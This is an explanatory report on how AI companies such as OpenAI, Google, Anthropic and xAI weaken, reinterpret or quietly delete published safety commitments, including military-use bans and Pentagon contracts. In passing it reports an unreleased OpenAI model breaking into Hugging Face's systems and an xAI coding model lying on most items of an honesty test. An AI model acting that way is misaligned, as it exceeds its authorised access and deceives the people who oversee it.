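# How AI companies revise their safety commitments after announcing them, and who notices

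## What companies promise in public, and how a published promise can change

AI companies publish promises about safety and sometimes change the wording. OpenAI's *Form 990 (2023)* (2024), the annual tax return that US nonprofits file, gave the company's mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI's *Form 990 (2024)* (2025), which chief executive Sam Altman signed on 17 November 2025, drops the word "safely" and the clause about financial return, giving the mission as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed the difference while reading the new form, and Fortune (2026) covered it in late February, three months after Altman signed.

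It is hard to say how much the edit matters. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a safety document from April of that year, already opened with almost the same short sentence, and it went on to commit the company to "safely developing and deploying highly capable AI systems". OpenAI may simply have updated the tax form to match wording it used elsewhere. Ebrahim linked the change to OpenAI's transformation from a nonprofit into a business increasingly focused on profit.

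Most of these promises are voluntary. A few laws now require the largest developers to publish a safety document, but the companies still decide what it says and can change it. A *weakening* is a change that reduces what a company has promised or gives it more discretion over whether to act. A *quiet revision* is a change to a published commitment that the company does not mention in any announcement. It still counts as quiet if it appears in a *changelog*, a dated list of what the company says it changed between versions.

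### Where the promises appear

The most practical promises are in usage policies, the rules on what customers may do with a company's models. OpenAI, for instance, forbids customers to use its tools for political campaigning or lobbying. A usage policy is normally a web page that the company can edit whenever it likes. In 2024, OpenAI deleted a ban on military use from its policy. The old text survives if the company keeps a copy or if a web archive such as the Wayback Machine, which stores dated copies of pages, captured it.

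Statements of principle are broader. OpenAI (2026) listed five principles in its public policy agenda, beginning with "Democratization". Such principles seldom contain anything an outsider could test, though some companies have used them to rule out whole areas of work. A company's leaders can change them without asking anyone, and here too the old wording survives only if the company or an archive keeps it.

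Safety frameworks are longer and more technical. They set out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. All twelve had some provision for updates, but they differed a good deal in who must agree to a change and what the public sees. The table gives seven of these provisions as METR quoted them.

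| Company | Who decides on a change | Promise about publication in the update clause |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose; the board approves, in consultation with the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust | New version public before it takes effect, with differences in a changelog |
| OpenAI | An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends; the company's leadership decides | None |
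| Google DeepMind | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the new version | None |
| Microsoft | The Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews | Public on adoption, "where appropriate" |
| Magic | The board approves a higher threshold, with input from outside advisers | None |
| G42 | An internal governance board proposes; the executive committee approves | None |
| xAI | Nobody named | Intends to publish updates |

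Only Anthropic promised a changelog in these clauses, but OpenAI also included one in the 2025 version of its framework. Outsiders also keep some earlier versions. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, has the full text of the first version of OpenAI's framework (OpenAI, 2023), except for the tables and example scenarios.

Companies have also made pledges to governments, and they cannot edit these alone. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that seven companies had agreed to eight voluntary commitments. The law firm WilmerHale's summary, *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023), lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Some of the commitments called for outside oversight, but Fortune (2023) pointed out that day that they did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.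 According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies intended the pledges to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The US National Archives now keeps that text, so it remains available after the administration that negotiated it left office.

The second set of pledges came out of a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks. METR counted four more that joined later. The companies also agreed to define thresholds for "intolerable" risk and not to develop or deploy models beyond them, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has a public update log with two entries, one for publication on 21 May 2024 and one for new signatories on 7 February 2025. A company that wants to retreat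 from the Seoul pledge therefore cannot change the text of the pledge, but it can stop acting on it or rewrite the framework meant to carry it out.

Mission statements are the vaguest of these documents, and there are unusually good records of OpenAI's. The organisation chooses the wording but has to file it with the tax authority every year. Each filing is separate and dated, so anyone can find a missing word by comparing two years' filings.

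### How an if-then rule works

The core of a safety framework is a set of if-then rules. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the company must have certain safeguards in place. Many frameworks add a *pause commitment*, a promise to stop training or releasing the model if the safeguards are missing.

OpenAI's rule on cyberattacks is a good example because the company has since had to apply it. The 2025 framework covers risks of "severe harm", by which OpenAI means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. For each area of risk it sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

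- without human intervention, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems;
- given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target.

A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet the Critical standard, it is to "halt further development".

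Several people have to make judgements before any of this takes effect. OpenAI's staff run automated tests and write up the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reads the report and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper testing first. A second document, the Safeguards Report, describes how the model could cause severe harm and how well each protection works. The group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. A board committee oversees the process.

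The rule had its first real case on August 7, 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI introduced stricter security controls and paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them, but let the rest continue. A reader who took "halt further development" to mean stopping all work would have expected a full pause. OpenAI's response complies with the rule's wording only if the company had already specified its Critical-level controls when it announced the finding.

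After another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI also paused some reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. Two days later, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with monitoring of all use that involves tools, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

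The rule did slow the company down for a few weeks, at some cost. But it left OpenAI to set the threshold, decide whether Astra had crossed it and decide whether the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August, when Astra was possibly at that level, that the rewrite was under way.

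Pause commitments are the hardest part of a safety framework for a company to keep. In December 2025 METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting deployment in nine. Seven months later, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), which reported the finding, added that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. The reviewers' conclusion is a good reason to compare the earlier and later texts, but it doesn't replace that comparison.

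### Five steps of disclosure

Companies differ in how much they tell the public when they weaken a commitment. A scale of five steps, from most open to least, makes the cases comparable:

1. The company names the weakening in an announcement.
2. The company announces an update but does not name the weakening.
3. The company records the change only in a changelog.
4. The company edits the page and leaves no record.
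5. The company deletes the page or passage and leaves no record.

Quiet revisions are those at steps 2 to 5. At step 2, the public at least knows there is a new version to read. At step 3, somebody has to open the document and find the list. At steps 4 and 5, an outsider needs an old copy and has to suspect that something has changed.

The scale measures disclosure at the time of the change, so an explanation that a company gives after a journalist calls does not move a case up. The step also does not depend on how much the company gave up, so a case can be at step 1 when a company abandons its most important promise, or at step 5 when it drops a trivial one.

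Some cases don't fit neatly into one step. The change to OpenAI's mission statement is closest to step 4 because readers had to compare two filings to see it, although the older filing is still public. It arguably also fits step 2 because the new wording was part of a well-known corporate restructuring.

### Changing, breaking and reinterpreting

A company can escape a commitment without changing its wording. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* sorts recent cases into "changing", "ignoring" and "evading" the rules. It draws on the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that monitors AI companies' safety policies.

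A company can weaken or strengthen a safety commitment by revising its published wording. Anthropic dropped the central pause commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. OpenAI, by contrast, made one of its rules stricter. In 2023 it reserved the Critical level in cybersecurity for a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects". The 2025 wording is "in many hardened real-world critical systems", so the new test covers every model that met the old one and some that would not have.

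A company breaks a commitment when it acts against one that is still in force. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, Gallagher reports, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI answered that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher considers this a clear breach, and objects that loss of control is arguably a bigger danger in a model that acts on its own than in a chatbot. If the framework made no exception for coding models, she is right about the breach, and xAI invented the exception afterwards.

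That defence comes close to reinterpretation, where a company keeps the words of a promise but adopts a convenient reading of them. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model at the High level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards at that level against misalignment, meaning a model causing harm on its own initiative. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said it had meant the requirement only for models that can also act autonomously over long periods. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

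The text mostly supports the critics. In OpenAI's table of thresholds, long-range autonomy appears in the column that describes the risk from a High cyber model. But the column of required safeguards calls for misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal use, without making them conditional on long-range autonomy. A second table gives OpenAI's reading some support, because it lists a report on misalignment safeguards, for models at High or Critical, as a potential response to long-range autonomy.

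Google's safety framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When asked for new risk evaluations, a spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the existing ones applied because Deep Think ran on the older model. Google later said it had also done further safety tests.

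Comparing two versions of a document will reveal changes to a commitment, but not whether the company has broken it or started to interpret it differently, because neither changes the text. A company that expects to break a rule can also avoid a breach by rewriting the rule first.

Companies are usually free to revise their safety commitments. OpenAI called its framework a "living document" in 2023 and again when it announced the 2025 version. All twelve frameworks that METR compared provide for updates, so a revision is not in itself a breach, however much it removes. But the way a company makes the revision can be a breach. The clause that METR quoted required Anthropic to publish a new version before the changes took effect and log the differences, so an unlogged edit would have broken a promise even if it improved the framework. OpenAI set similar conditions for lowering its safeguards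 when a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. It must publicly acknowledge that it is doing so, judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the rival.

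## Removing bans on military use: OpenAI in 2024 and Google in 2025

OpenAI used to bar customers from using its models for "military and warfare", and Google had pledged not to design AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. OpenAI deleted its ban in January 2024, and Google deleted its pledge in February 2025. Neither company mentioned the deletion when it published the new text. By May 2026, both had agreed to supply AI to the Pentagon's classified networks.

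### OpenAI's rewritten usage policy

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm", including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". It is unclear how firmly OpenAI meant to enforce the military ban. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) reports that in 2023 the company would not say whether it would enforce the ban, although the Pentagon and US intelligence agencies were increasingly interested in its products.

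On 10 January OpenAI replaced the page with a version that no longer contained the phrase "military and warfare". The new version prohibited customers from using the service to "harm yourself or others" and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example. OpenAI had also reworded and reformatted much of the rest of the page, so anyone comparing the two versions had to pick the missing phrase out of many other differences. In the changelog the company wrote, "We've updated our Usage Policies to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance." A later copy of OpenAI's *Usage Policies*, with entries up to October 2025, still has that line and still does not mention the military ban.

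The Intercept reported the deletion on 12 January, two days after the edit. Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology* (2024) credited The Intercept with finding it, and other outlets then reported it too.

Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, told The Intercept that the new rule still forbids anyone, including the military, from using the company's technology to develop or use weapons, injure people, destroy property or break into computer systems without authorisation. But armies also write software, process procurement orders and analyse intelligence, and a customer could now argue that the rule allows all of this. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supports US combat operations, had already speculated in public about using ChatGPT to help its analysts. When The Intercept asked whether the rule against harm covered all military use,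 Felix declined to say.

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, thought the shift from "military and warfare" to "weapons" let OpenAI support military operations as long as the work did not directly involve weapons development, narrowly defined. She objected that a weapon is part of a larger system that includes command and control, so a company that supplies the rest of the system is still involved in the weapon's use. For example, the old wording plainly excluded a model that sorts drone footage for the people who choose targets. Whether the new wording excludes it depends on whether OpenAI counts sorting the footage as using a weapon.

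OpenAI gave two reasons for the change. Felix first said that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember, since everyday users could now build their own versions of ChatGPT. The timing partly supports this, since OpenAI opened its GPT Store, a marketplace for these custom versions, on the same day, as OODA Loop noted. In a later email, Felix added that OpenAI wanted to pursue "national security use cases that align with our mission", such as cybersecurity tools it was planning with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Verdict quoted OpenAI as saying it was unclear whether the old policy would have allowed such beneficial work.

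Together, these answers amount to an admission that the rewrite changed the policy's substance as well as its wording. If the old ban might have blocked the DARPA project and the new rule does not, the change weakened OpenAI's commitment. The practical effect in January 2024 may have been small, since custom chatbots that The Intercept found on OpenAI's platform suggested that US military personnel were already using ChatGPT for paperwork.

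The OpenAI case belongs at step 3 of the disclosure scale because the company recorded an update in its changelog. It barely qualifies, since the entry did not indicate that OpenAI had removed a ban. Verdict attributed a sentence nearly identical to the one in the changelog to a blog post, which would put the case at step 2. The Intercept and OODA Loop both called the update unannounced.

### Google's list of applications it would not pursue

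Google's pledge had a much more public beginning. In 2018 the company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a petition in April asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the work, and dozens resigned the next month, according to Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. The employees' letter said that "Google should not be in the business of war". Google said it would not renew the contract, and days later, on 7 June, Pichai published AI principles. The Associated Press's *Google rules out using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2018) described the company as having "planted its ethical flag".

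Google set out seven general objectives, such as being "socially beneficial", and then a list headed "AI applications we will not pursue". It called the principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". In the same post, it promised to adapt its approach over time and said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

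The list had four entries, and Google did not treat them all alike when it revised the principles in 2025.

| What Google ruled out in 2018 | What remained after 4 February 2025 |
|---|---|
| Technologies likely to cause "overall harm"; where there was a material risk, Google would proceed only if benefits substantially outweighed it | A promise to assess whether benefits substantially outweigh potential risks |
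| Weapons, and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people | No specific promise |
| Technologies for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | No specific promise |
| Technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights | A promise to "stay consistent with" those principles |

Since 2018, Google had weighed the benefits of projects against their risks, but it had ruled out weapons and surveillance in advance. In 2025 it removed that exclusion, so it could weigh weapons and surveillance projects like any others.

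Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote Google's *Responsible AI* (2025), the blog post that accompanied the change. They began with the company's annual report on responsible AI and an updated version of its Frontier Safety Framework. Further down, under the heading "Updating AI Principles", they introduced three tenets: "Bold Innovation", "Responsible Development and Deployment" and "Collaborative Progress, Together". They mentioned neither the old principles' list of excluded applications nor its removal.

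Bloomberg Law's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025) reported the removal by 9 pm UTC that day, based on screenshots of the earlier page. Tiku and De Vynck (2025), in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, found an Internet Archive copy showing the list still in place on 30 January. Journalists therefore noticed the change within five days, and probably within hours.

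Google's change is a step 2 case, and more open than OpenAI's. Google told the public that it was changing its principles, gave national security as one of the reasons and published the new text. It also left Pichai's 2018 post on its website, so anyone who knew to look could still find the old list. Gizmodo found a note at the top of the post that read "We've made updates to our AI Principles" and directed readers to the current version. Google only avoided pointing out how the two versions differed.

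### Were the changes quiet?

Both revisions count as quiet because neither company named the deletion in an announcement, but the media quickly noticed Google's. SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) came out on the evening of the change, after Bloomberg's report. By the next morning, the news agency AFP and the Washington Post had also published reports, and the privacy group EPIC released a statement the same day. Bicheno (2025), in *If you don't like Google's AI principles… well, it has others*, wrote that Google "didn't highlight" the change but "plenty of media spotted it anyway", though he still called it "a relatively obscure tweak".

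OpenAI's edit took two days to surface and also got wide coverage. If either company hoped that nobody would notice, it failed.

Saying nothing about the deletion may also have helped Google get its general case for national security work into the coverage without having to explain why it no longer ruled out weapons. When reporters asked about the missing list, the company referred them to the blog post. AFP's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the post "made no mention of the promises". A spokesperson declined to answer the Washington Post's specific questions about weapons and surveillance. Bloomberg, AFP and the Post all printed the same sentence from Hassabis and Manyika about democracies leading in AI.

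Press attention led OpenAI to disclose more. On 10 January, the company gave clarity as its only reason for the change, and the public learned of the national security purpose because reporters kept asking.

The press may not catch every weakened commitment as quickly as it caught these two. The bans were short, plainly worded and on a subject reporters already followed, and Google itself drew attention to the page on the day it changed.

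### The case for lifting the bans, and the replies

OpenAI's appeal to clarity has some merit. The old policy listed "military and warfare" as an example of activity with a high risk of physical harm, so a customer could reasonably wonder whether it covered a cybersecurity tool that injures nobody. But OpenAI could have settled that by keeping the ban and adding an exception for cyber defence. Instead, it deleted the ban and then would not say how much military work the new rule covered, which left customers unsure what military work was allowed.

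Heidy Khlaaf, an engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, had written with OpenAI researchers in 2022 about the risks of military use. She thought the old policy was perfectly clear and the new one put legality ahead of safety. She argued that much warfare is lawful, and that using language models in it would make civilian casualties more likely because the models are inaccurate. Two years later, the Pentagon demanded that AI companies accept any lawful use, the standard she had worried about.

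In Google's more ambitious defence, Hassabis and Manyika argued that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that governments and international bodies had developed common standards since 2018. They also described a global competition for leadership in AI. They wrote that democracies should lead, and that companies that share democratic values should work with governments to build AI that "supports national security".

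Google's 2018 principles expressly allowed military work in cybersecurity, training and several other areas, and Google could have added more. The list it later deleted ruled out technology whose main purpose or implementation was to injure people, and surveillance outside international norms. The argument about democracies deserves to be taken seriously, because a democracy whose best companies refuse all military work may be at a disadvantage if authoritarian states use AI in their armed forces. But Google had never refused all military work, so a defence of the deletion has to show why it should consider those two uses. Google did not try to show this in its blog post.

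EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) called the new commitments imprecise and urged Google to honour its earlier ones. Amnesty International's *Google's shameful decision to reverse its ban on AI for weapons* (2025) quoted Amnesty researcher Matt Mahmoudi, who called the decision a "dangerous precedent" and cited the group's long record of work on AI in mass surveillance and discrimination.

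The most detailed reply came from Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind until June 2026. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (2026), he reports that Hassabis said in an interview after the update that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner thinks this cannot be true, because Hassabis had just announced the removal of two prohibitions. The most charitable reading is that Hassabis meant the test of benefits against risks, which Google kept. But Turner is right about weapons and surveillance, because Google had withdrawn a promise it used to make.

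In a longer essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Turner argues that weighing benefits and harms case by case is not a principle. He thinks a principle should bind people in advance, so that they cannot talk themselves out of it when the benefits look large. He also argues that Google could have both helped democracies and kept limits, by offering the Pentagon some uses and withholding others.

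In February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* (2026). This supports Google's side, since it shows the company could still turn down weapons work without a written ban. Turner accepts this, but points out that reviewers can only weigh a use they know about. A contest to build drone swarms is obviously about weapons, but when a company gives a military general access to a model, it may never learn what the military does with it.

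The old promises had gaps too. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) describes Google's Project Nimbus contract as providing AI tools to Israel's military and weapons manufacturers. That contract was running years before Google removed the list. Still, the list had some effect. Turner credits it with Google's 2018 decision to drop a bid for a $10 billion contract. He also quotes a New York Times report that, as late as March 2026, some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had given up a military contract in 2018 after its staff protested.

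### Contracts and the Pentagon's demand

Other companies changed course in the same period. In November 2024, Meta announced that US defence agencies and their contractors could use its Llama models, an exception to usage rules that otherwise prohibited military applications. That month, *The new 'land grab' for AI companies* (Hays, 2024) named Meta and OpenAI as examples of companies pursuing military contracts. By July 2026, Meta, xAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI all had defence contracts (*The rise of the military-technology complex*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026).

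The largest step came in July 2025, five months after Google dropped its list of banned uses, when the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The applications ranged from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting".

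Anthropic was in this group. It had also loosened its terms for national security customers but kept contractual bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion.

In a January 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department, which now calls itself the Department of War, to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Turner dates the memo to 9 January and gives contractors' deadline for accepting the language as 180 days later, on 8 July. A company that accepted it could still apply its own usage policy to the public, but the military would have to follow only the law.

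### Anthropic's refusal

Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline earlier than July. On 24 February he met its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to accept an "all lawful uses" term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to end their relationships with the company, The American Conservative reported.

On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in the department's systems posed "a significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. According to Turner, Hegseth at first claimed that military contractors had to stop using Claude even in work unrelated to the Pentagon, but later backed down.

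Anthropic sued. Employees of competing AI companies, including Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, filed a brief supporting it. Microsoft also filed a brief, but Google did not, although Turner had sent its lawyers several memos urging it to.

On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, reports that Lin found no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products and called the designation "unlawful retaliation". *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. But the government could not punish Anthropic outside the disputed contract for refusing its terms and criticising it in public.

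On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result in a case about the department's powers under a 2018 law on procurement security. The judges held, by two votes to one, that the department "had ample support" for treating Claude as a risk to its systems. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the ruling a victory for President Trump and the Pentagon. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

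Whoever wins, the dispute suggests that companies don't drop their military limits only out of greed. Anthropic had relaxed its terms and taken the Pentagon's money, but it kept its last two prohibitions, even though it lost a government customer and spent months in litigation as a result. The other companies could see what might happen if they refused. Turner told Google's lawyers that if Google let the threat against Anthropic stand, the government could use the same threat in every later negotiation with Google.

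### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon after Anthropic's refusal. It accepted "all lawful use" but said it had protected the same red lines on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Beatrice Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that, in response, customers boycotted ChatGPT, at least one senior employee resigned, and Sam Altman apologised for what he called a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it.

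Google followed on Monday 27 April 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that the company confirmed amending its existing Pentagon contract, and cites a source who put the signing at 4 pm. The amendment let the Pentagon use Google's models on classified work for "any lawful government purpose", a phrase that The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026) quotes from a report in The Information. More than 560 employees had published a letter opposing such a deal hours before the news came out.

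The agreement mentions the two subjects that Google's 2018 list covered. Google and the Pentagon wrote that the technology "is not intended for" mass surveillance inside the United States or for autonomous weapons that lack proper human control, and that it "should not be used" in either way. Experts told Beatrice Nolan that this wording places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, added that Google must remove technical safeguards that prevent the government from doing something lawful. He thought OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the Pentagon would not use the models for certain kinds of domestic surveillance. But OpenAI had published only a small part of the contract, and he warned that other clauses might undo the guarantee.

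The 2018 list would not necessarily have blocked this deal. Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, is a general-purpose product whose principal purpose is not to injure people, so Google could have argued that the ban did not cover supplying it. But the list also covered a technology's "implementation", and Google could hardly have honoured that part while giving up any say over how the Pentagon uses the model. Turner reports that Google "can't veto usage" under the agreement. Because Google had removed the list, it did not have to explain how the contract fitted a published promise.

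DeepMind had also made a promise that Google cannot edit. In 2018 the lab signed a pledge organised by the Future of Life Institute to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Hassabis and Dean signed it too. Turner believes the contract appears to violate the pledge. A signatory could reply that giving the Pentagon general access is not the same as supporting autonomous weapons. Turner anticipates this reply and answers that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility". Dean later left Google, but no public evidence connects his departure to the deal.

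Google's management defended the contract. The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) quoted a statement that the company was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" supporting national security. On 1 May, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* (2026) listed eight companies, including Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, that would deploy AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". Anthropic and Meta were not on the list.

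Protest stopped Maven in 2018 but did not stop this deal. The open letter gathered about a thousand signatures, fewer than the petition against Maven. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened tech workers and that Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists they used to organise. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that several employees have said publicly that they resigned over the deal. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, resigned in October and wrote a farewell letter urging her colleagues to "stay human".

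Many employees did not know there was a deal to protest. Turner learned of it from a group chat and writes that Google never announced it internally. An anonymous DeepMind researcher told Fortune that the closest management came to answering was a memo on "responsible AI" and military partnerships that did not acknowledge the agreement. PC Gamer noted that in 2026 Google still described its AI Principles as "north star standards" in its annual progress report.

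Anyone with an old copy of OpenAI's usage policy or Google's principles could see what had changed, but the terms that now govern military use are in contracts that the companies and the Pentagon can amend in private. The Intercept had to sue under the Freedom of Information Act to get more than 400 pages about the 2025 agreements, many of them heavily redacted. The files included one contract for OpenAI's work on classified networks. The Intercept (2026) also found in them that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for a special model with "minimal refusal rates". In September 2026 The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release the equivalent documents for the other companies.

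## Pages and phrases deleted without any notice

In early 2025 Anthropic removed from its website the voluntary commitments it had made to the Biden White House in 2023. Later that year OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement on its tax return. Neither company announced the deletion, so outsiders had to notice it for themselves. By contrast, OpenAI and Google at least told readers that there was a new text when they lifted their military bans.

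### Anthropic's missing White House pledge

Anthropic opened its commitments page in November 2024 so that outsiders could follow how it was keeping its promises. In *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue*, Swift (2024) reported that the page listed 72 promises made over the previous 16 months, starting with the White House pledge of July 2023. The company's policy chief called the page an effort to "Walk the walk when you talk the talk". Swift wrote that Anthropic had "quietly published" the list.

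By 6 March 2025, Anthropic had removed its 2023 pledge from its website. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) credits the Midas Project, a watchdog group, with noticing. The removed text included promises to share information about managing AI risks and to do research on bias and discrimination, the second and seventh of the White House's eight commitments. Anthropic left up its promises on AI-generated sexual abuse images and renamed the page from "Tracking Voluntary Commitments" to "Transparency Hub".

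President Trump had recently revoked Biden's executive order on AI and told federal agencies to promote AI "free from ideological bias", and several technology companies were taking diversity language off their websites. The timing made it easy to suspect that Anthropic was removing whatever the new administration disliked.

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied to the Midas Project's posts on X. "This isn't a change in substance and has caused some confusion," he wrote, adding that the company was working on a fix and still followed the White House commitments. People of Color in Tech took him to mean that the removal was unintentional, but in the words it quotes, he doesn't say so or explain how the text disappeared.

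Anthropic later restored the pledge, which is the fourth of eight voluntary commitments listed in the copy of the page updated on 28 August (Anthropic, 2025). Another copy also lists the pledge. It is labelled "Last updated Nov 19, 2024" (Anthropic, 2024) but describes the launch of the Anthropic Economic Index, a research project that began in February 2025, so it could date from just before the deletion or from after Anthropic restored the pledge. In either case, Anthropic had edited the page without changing its date, so readers could not use the date to check for changes.

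The restored entry contains little detail. Most parts of the August page end with a line listing the commitments they relate to, such as the G7's code of conduct for AI developers or the Seoul commitments. None of these lines includes the 2023 pledge, even in parts on subjects it obviously covers, such as outside testing and information sharing. Readers can see that Anthropic still lists the pledge, but not which practices the company counts towards it.

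Clark's answer holds up reasonably well on substance. In the August version, Anthropic still said publicly that it researched discriminatory model outputs and shared information through an industry forum and with government testing institutes, though that doesn't prove the company kept every promise.

### What the deletion did to the pledge

Anthropic's pledge formally remained in place after the company deleted the text from its website. The White House document has no procedure for withdrawing. Trump's repeal of the executive order did not end the pledge, since the companies had made it separately. The government's copy also stayed online.

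But the pledge was never enforceable. The White House called it "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the document sets no penalty for breaking it. Companies are held to such promises mostly by the risk of embarrassment, which depends on somebody being able to show what a company promised and what it has done since. The government archive preserves the promise, and Anthropic's page was supposed to record what the company had done since. Without the entry, a reader could no longer tell that the company still recognised the pledge.

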